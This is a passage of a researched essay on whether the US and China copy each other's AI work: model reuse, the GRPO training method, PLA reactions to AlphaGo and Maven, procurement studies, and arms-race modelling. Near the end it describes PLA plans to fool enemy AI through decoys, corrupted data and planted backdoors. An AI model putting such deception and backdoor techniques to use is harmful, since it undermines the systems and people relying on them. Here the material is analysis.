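观察者网's *在华收入才占2%，美国政客也容不下* (2026), a Chinese article on the dispute, names Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as four of the suppliers. Their customers also include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and some have US government contracts. The article accuses American politicians of forcing companies to choose between Chinese customers and government work, even though Mercor reportedly earned only about 2% of its revenue from China in the second quarter of 2026. That figure is compatible with the Forbes estimate because one company's revenue share doesn't measure the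 size of the whole trade. Dagher (2026) argues in *America Must Protect Its Training Data* that Washington could stop the sales under existing law.

This trade complicates the case against Chinese labs. If a Chinese model solves a problem the way Claude does, it may have learned from Claude's answers, or both models may have learned from examples written by the same American contractor. Suppliers probably write different material for different customers, but they may well use some of the same experts and instructions.

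### Group relative policy optimization

The best-known Chinese training method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used to train R1. Reinforcement learning works better when it measures whether an answer was better than expected. The older standard method, PPO, trains a second model to predict how well the first will do. This second model is often about as large as the first, so it uses a lot of memory and computing power.

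GRPO does without the second model. The model being trained answers the same question several times (64 in DeepSeek's experiments), and GRPO compares each answer's score with the average for the group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the score of answer i, and std(r) is the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they vary. A_i is called the advantage. Training makes the tokens in an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

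For each token, training tries to increase:

min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · KL

The ratio ρ is the token's probability in the updated model divided by its probability in the model that wrote the answer. The clip function keeps that ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε so that a few lucky answers don't change the model too much. If ε is 0.2, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% adds no further credit. KL measures how far the model has moved from a reference version, and β sets the size of the penalty for that distance.

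Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. In the last row of the table, all four answers are correct, but one loses 0.02 for untidy code.

| Scores | Answer considered | GRPO advantage | Advantage without dividing by std(r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | The correct one | +1.73 | +0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | The wrong one | −1.73 | −0.75 |
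| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | The untidy one | −1.73 | −0.015 |

GRPO therefore penalizes slightly untidy code as severely as a wrong answer. Cursor's team avoided this by leaving out the division. The team also removed GRPO's adjustment for answer length, following Dr. GRPO, a revised version that researchers based mainly in Singapore published in 2025.

In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, a team led by Meta researchers published SWE-RL, which used GRPO to teach a Llama model to fix software bugs. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that the model solved 41% of the problems in a standard test, the best result for a medium-sized model. Meta was copying a rival's recent work, whereas Cursor's use of GRPO in 2026 is closer to drawing on a common source, because by then the method was standard textbook material. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), for example, explains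 how it differs from PPO.

The idea of comparing answers within a group also predates DeepSeek. In 2019, researchers in Amsterdam proposed comparing several attempts with one another. Less than three weeks after DeepSeek's paper, researchers at the Canadian company Cohere recommended a similar method for language models, which they seem to have reached independently. After Cursor removed the division, its method was close to the 2019 idea.

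Some ideas have gone from America to China and back. In 2024 Meta researchers published a way to train a model to predict several tokens at once. DeepSeek used a version of it in V3, and Cursor later added similar prediction layers to Composer 2. The extra layers predict the next few tokens and the main model checks them together, so it generates text faster.

Meta and Cursor published their methods, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reveal too little about their training for outsiders to know whether their best models use GRPO.

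### The American response

Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models and needed a different strategy. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since 2019. Altman's remark and its timing suggest that DeepSeek influenced the decision, though OpenAI had other competitors with open models.

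Lambert and Brand's download figures show that the French company Mistral led among open models at first, then Meta did with Llama. Chinese models took the lead only in 2025, so OpenAI was not adopting a Chinese invention. American companies have since released several alternatives, including Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines. The larger gpt-oss model and Nemotron 3 Super have been popular, reaching roughly 17 to 20 times Lambert and Brand's adoption target for models of that size.

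The chairmen want the Trump administration to give American developers of open-weight models access to federal computing power and to have government agencies use their products. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, had asked in July for stronger support for American AI, tighter export controls, and limits on contractors' use of Chinese models (IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models*). The administration is considering a milder measure that would require companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. Reuters reports that officials hope this will discourage the models' use without angering American industry or Beijing.

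The chairmen's proposal resembles the Chinese policy they condemn. They complain that Chinese labs benefit from state investment and subsidised computing, while asking the US government to provide American labs with computing power and customers. Washington has supported new technologies this way for decades, so the idea isn't Chinese, but the chairmen explicitly justify it as a response to China's success. If the government adopts the proposal to counter China, it will be mirroring Chinese policy.

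Some Chinese companies may be making their models less open. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial customers to negotiate separate agreements with the developer, and Chinese officials have reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. American companies could then end up offering more open models while Chinese companies offer fewer.

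Cursor may stop using Chinese models altogether. Constantin (2026) reports in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing them out because of "geopolitical risk", though it has made no decision. Another reason is probably Cursor's growing access to computing power, which reduces its need for another company's base model. By June, Cursor was working with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on a model trained from scratch without Kimi, according to 虎嗅网's *Cursor发布1.5T参数新模型并推出Origin平台，SpaceX以600亿美元股票完成收购* (2026). SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, and Cursor (2026) announced that it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips.

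### Does permission matter?

Airbnb's use of Qwen is ordinary trade, even though no money changes hands. The company wanted an inexpensive tool for customer service, and using a Chinese one doesn't make American AI development resemble China's. Cursor went further and built its own model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot. This is copying, even though Moonshot allowed it.

The Chinese labs accused of distillation allegedly used false accounts to get around American labs' terms, while American companies that build on Chinese models mostly use what the developers chose to give away. That difference matters for fairness, but not for whether one side copied the other. Cursor started with all of Kimi's parameters, while a lab that trains on Claude's answers never sees Claude's parameters.

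American copying is easier to document than Chinese copying because companies have less reason to hide permitted use. Cursor could publish a detailed account of how it used Kimi, while a Chinese lab that broke Anthropic's terms has strong reason not to disclose it. Counting known cases would therefore overstate how common American copying is relative to Chinese copying.

If American agencies are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K2, the predecessor of K2.5, on data from GPT-4o, some of the ability in Composer 2, an American product, may have originally come from an American model by way of a Chinese one.

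A bigger difference is which companies depend on the rival's work. The Chinese labs accused of using American models' answers include the makers of China's best models. No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google built their best models on Chinese weights, and these American models are ahead of the Chinese ones. The known American users of Chinese models are mostly companies that want a good, cheap model and can't afford to train their own or would rather not.

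## Whether the two militaries copy each other's AI programmes

Neither military can download the other's AI systems, as Cursor could with the Chinese model it built on, so each has to learn from what its rival publishes, demonstrates or uses in a war. The PLA has not fought a major war in nearly five decades and has studied American wars instead, which has strongly influenced what it wants from AI. There is much less evidence that it has copied particular American programmes, and some of those programmes began as responses to China.

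### From the Gulf War to intelligentization

In early 1991 the United States and its allies defeated Iraq in six weeks with stealth aircraft, precision bombs and networks that passed targets from sensors to pilots. Kumar (2026), in *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026*, writes that the war showed Beijing how obsolete its arsenal was, much of it reverse-engineered from Soviet weapons. Kumar also writes that the later Iraq War led the PLA to adopt joint warfare, in which the services fight under one commander, and to set up regional joint commands in 2015 and 2016. The United States had organised its forces this way for decades, so the PLA was probably copying it, though in organisation rather than AI.

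Elsa Kania, an American researcher on the Chinese military, calls this habit "learning without fighting" in an essay for the Hoover Institution. The PLA describes its modernization in three overlapping stages. Mechanization brought modern ships, tanks and aircraft, informatization linked them with data networks, and intelligentization is adding AI.

In November 2014 the US defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a search for new military technology that became known as the Third Offset Strategy. An offset uses technology to cancel out a rival's advantage, usually in numbers. American planners counted nuclear weapons as the first offset, and stealth, precision strike and battle networks as the second. For the third, they looked to learning machines, teams of humans and machines, and autonomous weapons linked by networks. Kania writes that PLA strategists tracked the strategy from the start,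 and that China's reaction to it shaped the PLA's priorities under Xi Jinping. In October 2017 Xi called on the PLA to speed up intelligentization.

But according to Kania, Pentagon leaders adopted the Third Offset because China and Russia were building better battle networks and weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. China had learned the value of such networks by watching the Americans use them against Iraq. Soviet officers had also written about linking sensors directly to long-range weapons in the 1970s and 1980s, and both American and Chinese strategists read their work. It is therefore hard to say which country copied the other's general ideas.

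The PLA also wanted to do more than catch up. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who ran the science and technology commission of the PLA's commanding body, the Central Military Commission (CMC), saw AI as a rare chance to leapfrog ahead. "Whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted!" he warned, as quoted in Kania's *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare* (2017). Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from PLA-related journals and newspapers for the American research organisation RAND. They describe the PLA's most ambitious goal as matching or exceeding the US military by mid-century. Because the PLA measures itself against the US military, it is likely to want many of the same capabilities.

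All this is good evidence that American ideas pushed the PLA towards AI. But Kania's studies, including *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), rely on what Chinese officers and scholars publish, and an officer who wants money for AI has a reason to mention the Americans. China had also funded AI research since the late 1980s under the 863 Plan, a state technology programme, so it would probably have looked for military uses of modern AI even without the Third Offset, though perhaps later.

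### AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by Google's London-based lab DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go by four games to one. In May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie by three games to none. Go has too many possible positions for a computer to search them all, so AlphaGo used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It improved by playing against itself. PLA strategists thought battlefield commanders needed the same kind of judgement.

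The PLA reacted quickly to AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. The journal *China Military Science* dated its summary of a workshop on the match and military command 2 April 2016, less than three weeks after the final game. In August the CMC's Joint Staff Department cited the victory when it called for AI in the PLA's joint command system. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) says that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but that its early views on military AI were formed "not by a war but by a game".

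A Columbia University dissertation from 2025 tried to measure the reaction. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI*, used a collection of over 11,000 Chinese military publications and a technique called the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without a given event:

effect_t = Y_t − Σ w_j · X_jt

Here Y_t is the number of military publications on AI in year t, and X_jt is the number in a comparison series j, such as papers on another technology. The researcher chooses the weights w_j so that the weighted sum follows Y as closely as possible before the event. After the event, the sum estimates what Y would have been without it. If the sum were 100 papers in a given year and the PLA published 160, the estimated effect would be 60 papers.

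Xiao found that AlphaGo caused a significant increase in the PLA's publications on AI, and calls it a "Sputnik moment" for China. But AI research was booming everywhere in 2016, and that October the White House published an AI research strategy that Kania thinks also worried Beijing. Separating AlphaGo's effect from the effects of such events is difficult with any comparison series. Publication counts also measure attention, since officers can write a lot about a technology before anyone builds it.

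Xiao also found that the PLA saw DeepMind's success as a signal of American power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese military researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". This view was only partly right, because DeepMind was a British lab and its American owner, Google, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for the Pentagon's Project Maven after employees protested.

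The PLA was responding to what it took for an American state capability, but the US military had no such programme for it to copy. DeepMind had published AlphaGo's methods, and the US military used the same line of research. In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest called AlphaDogfight, in which an AI pilot won all five simulated fights against a human F-16 pilot. The following year PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, reported that AI opponents were beating Chinese pilots in simulators. Given the dates, the PLA could have copied DARPA, but AlphaGo is an obvious common source for both.

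### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement requests are better evidence of the PLA's plans than articles by its scholars. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

The three CSET researchers used keywords and an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-mini, to pick these requests out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model also translated the requests. The researchers then read a large subset themselves and consulted the original Chinese. They focused on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and left most robots, autonomous vehicles and chips for later studies.

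CSET found the PLA experimenting with AI on land, at sea, in the air, in space, in computer networks and in what the PLA calls the cognitive domain, meaning people's emotions, beliefs and reasoning. Most of the PLA's requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. CSET takes this as a sign of prototypes and trials, and thinks the PLA may not expect much from any single project. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Some asked for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, or for DeepSeek's models.

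Like any study of procurement notices, the review can't show whether the systems worked. Its definition of an AI-related request includes hardware that "may" support AI, and the researchers included doubtful cases in space and cyber operations. In some space requests, the Chinese word for "target" may mean only an object to detect, so a request that sounds like preparation for an attack could be for ordinary tracking. CSET doesn't count the requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Outsiders can't easily check CSET's interpretation of the requests because the originals are no longer online and CSET doesn't cite them individually.

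*China's AI Arsenal* (2026), an essay in Foreign Affairs based on CSET's research, finds some of the requests "strikingly similar" to American programmes. The table adds projects from other sources and gives the most likely explanation for each.

| What the PLA wants | Closest American programme, or the American strength it is aimed at | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A "collaborative tactical cloud" for fire and reconnaissance, and control of more than 80 aircraft at once over 200 miles | Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control; Joint Fires Network | Convergence, with some borrowed ideas |
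| Software that finds and tracks targets in satellite, radar and video data | Maven Smart System | Convergence and common source |
| Large numbers of small, cheap drones | Replicator | Earlier Chinese work and lessons from Ukraine |
| AI that picks out submarines in sonar data and ships in data from many sensors | American submarines and surface ships | Countering |
| Tools to track satellites and interfere with their signals | American satellites | Countering |
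| Decision aids for officers whom their leaders don't trust | None with the same purpose | A Chinese problem |
| Forecasts of unrest, and deepfakes | Older American forecasting projects; a special forces request | Convergence |
| Ways to deceive enemy AI | American AI for targeting | Countering |

### Networks, targeting software and drones

Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control is the Pentagon's effort to connect the sensors, commanders and weapons of all its services. The Joint Fires Network does a similar job for American forces in the Indo-Pacific. In December 2026 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence forum that China had surprised him by creating "literally their own version" of the Joint Fires Network and adding AI to it so quickly (Trevithick 2026, *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*).

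Rounds may well have seen classified evidence that the Chinese network exists, but his remark doesn't show where China got the idea, and China had its own reason to build one. The PLA has missiles meant to hit American aircraft carriers hundreds or thousands of miles away, and a 2024 satellite photograph shows a full-size, carrier-shaped target in a Chinese desert. A ship keeps moving while a missile is in flight, so a long-range missile needs new information about its target after launch. The PLA would need a network to find and follow the carriers even if the Pentagon had never built the Joint Fires Network.

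The PLA has probably borrowed some American military thinking. In 2021, a few years after the US Army began promoting "multi-domain" operations, the PLA started to discuss a concept called multi-domain precision warfare. CSET describes this as using AI to help find and strike weak points in an enemy's military system. The similar name and later date are consistent with copying, but the purpose is closer to countering American forces, because the PLA had been working on ways to paralyse a networked enemy since it saw how much those forces relied on their networks.

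Maven is harder to classify. According to Arab Reform Initiative's *AI and the US-Israel-Iran War*, the US military supplies satellite images and information about its troops and munitions. Software from the American company Palantir combines them, and analytical systems, including Anthropic's Claude, help interpret the result and recommend targets. Amazon provides the cloud computing. PLA units have asked for parts of such a system, including software to recognise objects in images and to match intelligence from several sources to a location.

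Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026) describes a design by researchers at the PLA's Rocket Force University of Engineering that covers almost the whole targeting process. The design, set out in studies published before the war, would combine drone video, intercepted signals, satellite images and public reports to produce plans and pass targets to weapons.

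The Pentagon started Maven in 2017, so the PLA had plenty of time to study it. But Israel and Ukraine have also built AI systems to help commanders, CSET describes combining sensor data on ships as a common use of AI, and the basic methods are public. The PLA may have copied Maven, but nothing published about the Chinese projects includes an instruction to imitate it or a detail that only Maven's designers would have chosen.

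The case that China copied the US is weakest for cheap drones. The Pentagon announced Replicator, its plan to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems, in August 2023, but *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), from the US-based Institute for the Study of War, notes that the PLA had invested heavily in AI-enabled drones and swarms before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. By May 2018, a Chinese state company had flown 200 fixed-wing drones together, after earlier flights with 67 and 119.

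The Pentagon's flight of 103 drones was not a reply to China's flight of 67, although the two countries' swarm flights look like a contest. The US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 drones in 2015, and Chinese media celebrated the flight of 67 in November 2016 as a world record. The Pentagon revealed its flight in January 2017 but had made it in October 2016, before the Chinese announcement. As Kania warns, the number of drones is also a poor measure of how well a swarm works.

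Both militaries have since had a common source of lessons in the war in Ukraine. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how militaries elsewhere moved money into autonomous weapons, drone defences and AI for command after drones proved decisive there.

### Finding American ships and replacing judgement

The PLA's requests differ most from American programmes in areas where the two forces have different weaknesses. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones, and the PLA would face them in a war over Taiwan. It has asked for AI to recognise submarines by their sound, improve the homing of torpedoes and make three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. It also wants maps of ocean noise, temperature and salinity, because all three affect sonar. A computer trained on the normal sounds of the sea can detect a submarine more easily.

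This is countering, though some of what the PLA requested may also have civilian uses. CSET acknowledges that a map of underwater temperatures can help with fishing and weather forecasting, but assumes a military or security purpose because the PLA is the buyer. That assumption is reasonable, although the PLA's navy may also want the map for weather forecasting.

The PLA has asked for algorithms to work out satellites' orbits, estimate what they can do and detect when they change course. It has also asked for AI to find and interfere with satellite signals. American forces depend on satellites for communication and targeting, so this also looks like an effort to counter them. The tracking is less distinctive than the interference, because the United States also wants to know where other countries' satellites are.

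The PLA has its own reason for wanting some of its decision support systems, software that gathers and analyses data and proposes courses of action to commanders. *China's AI Arsenal* explains that China's leaders don't trust the PLA's chain of command and worry that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. PLA newspapers have complained for years about officers who can't judge a situation or make a decision. The PLA may have borrowed some of its tools from the United States, but American commanders use similar software mainly to plan operations and manage forces.

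*China's AI Arsenal* warns that the PLA may be tempted to let software replace officers' judgement, though this is CSET's inference and not something the PLA has announced. American policy, by contrast, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained people. PLA authors have also warned against relying too heavily on AI. According to Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive*, PLA Daily has called for commanders to train with bad advice from AI so that they learn when to overrule it. In 2024, Lieutenant General He Lei urged that humans keep making decisions about life and death.

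### Predicting unrest and shaping opinion

Several PLA units want software that reads news, social media and business data to predict social unrest and political tension. Others want to map how opinions spread online. One request was for a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body, with a library of video, audio, pictures and text in at least ten languages. The PLA also asked for four deepfake detection models and three sets of test data.

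The US has also sought tools to predict unrest and manipulate opinion, so *China's AI Arsenal* overstates the contrast when it treats these as additions to what American decision-support programmes do. In 2007 DARPA started a project to forecast political crises for American commanders, and an American intelligence research agency later paid for a system that predicted protests in Latin America from public data. The Intercept, an American news site, reported in 2023 that US Special Operations Command wanted deepfake technology for influence operations. The PLA could have copied any of these, but both militaries had reasons to want such tools, and no public evidence links the American projects to the Chinese requests.

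A clearer difference is that some of the Chinese tools are meant for use inside China. One request was for portable deepfake systems for Tibet, and another included such systems in a set with loudspeakers and drones for public announcements. PLA units also wanted to scan phones and social media accounts for gambling, foreign websites and other signs of risk, possibly among their own soldiers. Watching the Pentagon would not explain these requests, which follow from the Communist Party's concern with domestic control.

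### Fooling the enemy's algorithms

The PLA is also preparing to attack enemy AI. Defense One reports that PLA Daily sorts these attacks by target. Soldiers can corrupt the enemy's data with decoys, false signals, or coatings that make one vehicle look like another to a camera or radar. They can mislead its algorithms by behaving in ways the models were not trained on. They can also overload its computing power by flooding sensors with noise, or destroy it by striking data centres.

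In an exercise at the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, a Blue Force playing the enemy fired on what its sensors and AI-assisted targeting identified as Red artillery. Many of the guns were decoys, and the firing gave away Blue's positions. Red destroyed more than half of Blue's fire units. China's specialised Blue Force units have long imitated foreign armies, including the American one. In this exercise, the PLA imitated a possible enemy's use of AI in order to practise defeating it.

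Some of the methods the PLA is using to counter an enemy that relies on AI did not originate in China. A 2024 study by PLA researchers lists techniques from the worldwide research literature on AI security, such as planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. DARPA and the American intelligence research agency IARPA have their own projects to protect models from deception and backdoors. Defense One also links the PLA's interest in such methods to Ukraine, where both armies try to hide from sensors that cover most of the battlefield.

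### American programmes built with China in mind

Replicator is a Pentagon programme to field large numbers of cheap drones. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it, she said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The programme is therefore meant to counter China rather than copy it, although it makes the two arsenals more alike.

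The PLA has long looked for weapons that a weaker force could use against a stronger one's most valuable equipment, and Kania describes its interest in swarms that could overwhelm an American carrier's defences. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, has proposed filling the Taiwan Strait with thousands of drones to make it hard for the PLA to cross. Each side is now preparing to use cheap drones against the other's expensive ships. Ukraine had already shown that such drones could damage a much stronger fleet, so it would be difficult to prove that the Pentagon took the idea from China.

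China also helped to justify wider American plans. Kania writes that concern about China's rise in AI influenced calls for a national strategy before the White House launched the American AI Initiative in February 2019. Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, wrote of increasingly capable adversaries when he set up Maven, but the project's first job was to sort the backlog of drone video from the war against the Islamic State.

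The US military has openly copied a foreign drone, Iran's Shahed-136. American engineers studied a Shahed and produced LUCAS, a similar cheap attack drone that the Pentagon deployed to the Middle East in December 2025. No comparable case involving a Chinese military AI system is public, which could be because the Pentagon has found nothing worth copying or has had no captured system to examine.

The Pentagon may be closer to imitating China in how it buys technology. CSET thinks the PLA's short contracts and rapid trials should strengthen the case for reforming American military purchasing. If Congress or the Pentagon changes its rules for that reason, it will be mirroring China. But the Pentagon opened an office to buy commercial technology quickly, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, in 2015, well before the requests that CSET studied. Kania also found that China's plan to bring civilian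 technology into the PLA drew partly on a close study of successful American defence innovation. The PLA could still learn from the Americans about opening contracts to new companies, since many of its requests require bidders to have been in business for at least three years.

### What PLA authors learned from the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used Maven to help choose targets. This gave Chinese researchers a chance to see a system they had been reading about used in a large war. The PLA's official website has published an article, *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*, on how the US military is using Maven to drive its AI transformation.

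Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that PLA Daily called the war a turning point on 23 April. The newspaper said AI had for the first time played a part in every stage of operations, from analysing intelligence to assessing the results of strikes. It urged the PLA to adopt AI faster, especially to warn of threats and predict an enemy's intentions. This is the clearest recent case of a PLA publication citing American practice as a reason to build similar systems.

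Other PLA authors were more interested in what made the American system work. Kuang Lasheng of the Academy of Military Science (AMS) argued that years of spying, surveillance and rehearsal had supplied the data that let AI speed up targeting. In his view, powerful algorithms are of little use if the information is old or unreliable. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology studied Maven's role in combining intelligence, ranking targets and planning routes. If the PLA followed these authors, it would need to watch its likely targets for years before a war, because copying Maven's software would not be enough.

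Several authors looked for ways to beat such a system. Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, also of the AMS, wrote that a weaker side could attack the networks that advanced weapons depend on, and use cheap drones to exhaust costly interceptors. A think tank affiliated with the MSS pointed out in May that AI's growing role in targeting makes commercial data centres targets for physical attack. These lessons come from Iran's side of the war as much as from America's, and they are more about countering such a system than copying it.

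Some Chinese accounts of the war are inaccurate. In *深度运用于美伊冲突，AI是否正在改变战争？*, published by 川观新闻, two Sichuan University researchers describe Maven as a model that the Pentagon began developing with Anthropic in 2024. Maven actually started in 2017. They also blame AI and an outdated database for an American missile strike that they say killed 168 girls at a school in Minab, but cite no source for that explanation. The researchers are civilians and don't speak for the PLA, but their article suggests how a distorted account of an American system can spread in China.

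By autumn, some PLA writing was more cautious about technology. On 1 October, *军规先于算法* (2026) argued in PLA Daily that a technical advantage doesn't automatically become fighting power. It said muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war through technology alone. In November, *理解把握智能化战争认知方式变革* (2026) argued that commanders should stop looking for the single best plan. It said AI should quickly produce several plans, with the odds and drawbacks of each, and let the commander choose one that is good enough and easy to adapt. This approach is very different from playing Go, where the rules never change and both players can see the whole board.

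The war seems to have confirmed the PLA's existing ideas more than it gave the PLA new ones. Much of the PLA's research on networks and AI targeting predates the war. Breaking Defense cautions that the publications don't prove the PLA has changed its doctrine, forces or purchases. The PLA's procurement requests from after April 2026 would be a better test. If they include particular Maven features that earlier requests and Chinese studies lacked, that would be the best public evidence so far that the PLA is copying an American AI programme.

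## How misjudging the rival affects the race

After the Iran war, PLA authors urged their own side to adopt AI faster, and American officials regularly cite China to urge the same at home. Each side reacts to what it believes about the other, whether or not that belief is right. If Washington wrongly thinks that China is making an all-out effort to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), it may speed up its own work, which would give Beijing a real American effort to respond to.

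### Richardson's arms race model

In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, described this kind of feedback with a pair of equations. One side's effort, x, changes over time as follows:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

Here y is the rival's effort, and k measures how strongly the first side reacts to it. The coefficient a measures how much cost holds back further increases as the first side's effort grows. The term g is the effort the first side would make regardless of the rival. Richardson used g to represent national grievances, but for AI it would include the hope of profit. The rival's effort follows the same equation with x and y swapped.

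Suppose a = 1, k = 0.5 and g = 10 for both sides. Each side's effort settles at 20, where the reaction to the rival (0.5 × 20) plus the independent effort of 10 balances the drag of 20. Now suppose each side overestimates the other's effort by half. At 20, each estimates the other's effort at 30, so its own effort grows at a rate of 0.5 × 30 + 10 − 20 = 5. Each also overestimates the other's growth and responds to it, so their efforts level off only at 40. If each side sees double the true effort, the reaction cancels out the drag, and effort rises by 10 in every unit of time, however high it already is.

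| What each side sees | Where both settle |
|---|---|
| Half the rival's true effort | 13.3 |
| The true effort | 20 |
| One and a half times the true effort | 40 |
| Double the true effort | No stable level |

If only one side overestimates its rival by half, that side settles at 28 and its well-informed rival at 24. Good intelligence therefore doesn't protect a country from the other side's mistakes.

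These numbers only illustrate the logic. Nobody has measured k for the United States or China, and no single number can represent chips, researchers and weapons together. In the model, a stronger rival always provokes more effort, but a real government that thinks it is hopelessly behind might give up or compete in some other way.

Misjudgment also does less damage when less of each side's effort is a reaction to the rival. With k = 0.1 and g = 18, both sides again settle at 20, but overestimating each other by half takes them only to about 21. American companies may be closer to this case. In the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan attributes their spending on computing to a race among the American labs. He cites estimates that this spending will reach a trillion dollars or more in 2027. OpenAI would want to beat Anthropic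 and Google even if China had no AI industry. Fear of China probably has more influence on government policy, such as export controls and resistance to regulation.

Armed forces may react to each other more strongly. Qi Haotian, a scholar at Peking University, writes in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026) that each side often sees the other's new deployments as pressure and devotes "equivalent or greater resources" to catching up. Taken literally, this would make k at least as large as a, so there would be no stable level even if both sides had perfect information. But Qi gives no spending figures and is probably describing a tendency.

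### An American story?

The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are racing to build AGI while China mainly wants to use AI to develop its economy. The Chinese government hopes that wide adoption will help the country move away from low-cost exports, and it promoted adoption harder after DeepSeek's success. The article found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI.

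Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that China is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studied the rhetoric of the race and concluded that the story of China racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, but others may be inflating the threat, and much of the lobbying comes from technology companies.

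The story of a race with China has been useful to American AI companies. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), OpenAI has argued that rules on copyrighted material would hurt America's chances in the AGI race against China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how talk of an arms race has led politicians in both parties to avoid rules that might slow American companies.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first country to automate AI research will improve its models faster and faster, build weapons that nobody can resist and stay ahead permanently. On this view, a lead of a few months could decide who wins, so even a small overestimate of China's capabilities would seem to justify a large American response.

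Chinese writers often describe their own country's aims in more practical terms. In *China's AI Strategy*, Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, compares the American pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's quest for immortality, and Chinese AI to a skilled craftsman who keeps improving at particular jobs. Di still wants China to compete hard, but for customers. He wants it to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to win foreign markets for its AI, at a loss if necessary.

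The argument that Americans invented the race has some weaknesses. *Against racing to AGI* and the paper by Rendall and colleagues share two authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Both papers cite the lack of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons, but China has since restricted travel by some AI engineers and proposed new limits on technology exports. R. David Edelman, who advised President Obama on technology, says in the Brookings podcast that people in the United States often use talk of a race to justify policies they already want, but he thinks racing is "more baked into the dynamic in China".

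### The evidence that China is racing

Johnson (2025) makes the main opposing case in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, using Chinese plans as evidence. China's 2017 national AI plan included research on general AI. The city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 the city published measures to explore "new paths toward AGI". In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, to seize the initiative in AI. A State Council plan that August set targets for spreading AI through the economy by 2027, 2030 and 2035.

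Matthew Johnson reads these as steps towards a single goal, with adoption and frontier research supporting each other. The early steps can be read differently, because the Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI. The passages he quotes from the August 2025 plan concern AI agents, scientific models and industry, and none includes AGI as a target.

The evidence became stronger in March 2026, when China's new Five-Year Plan called for exploring routes to AGI. Zilan Qian points out in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the plan lists this separately from general-purpose large models, which makes the milder translation hard to defend. But the plan's executive summary does not mention the goal. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", and thinks scientists and companies are gradually persuading officials to take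 the idea seriously.

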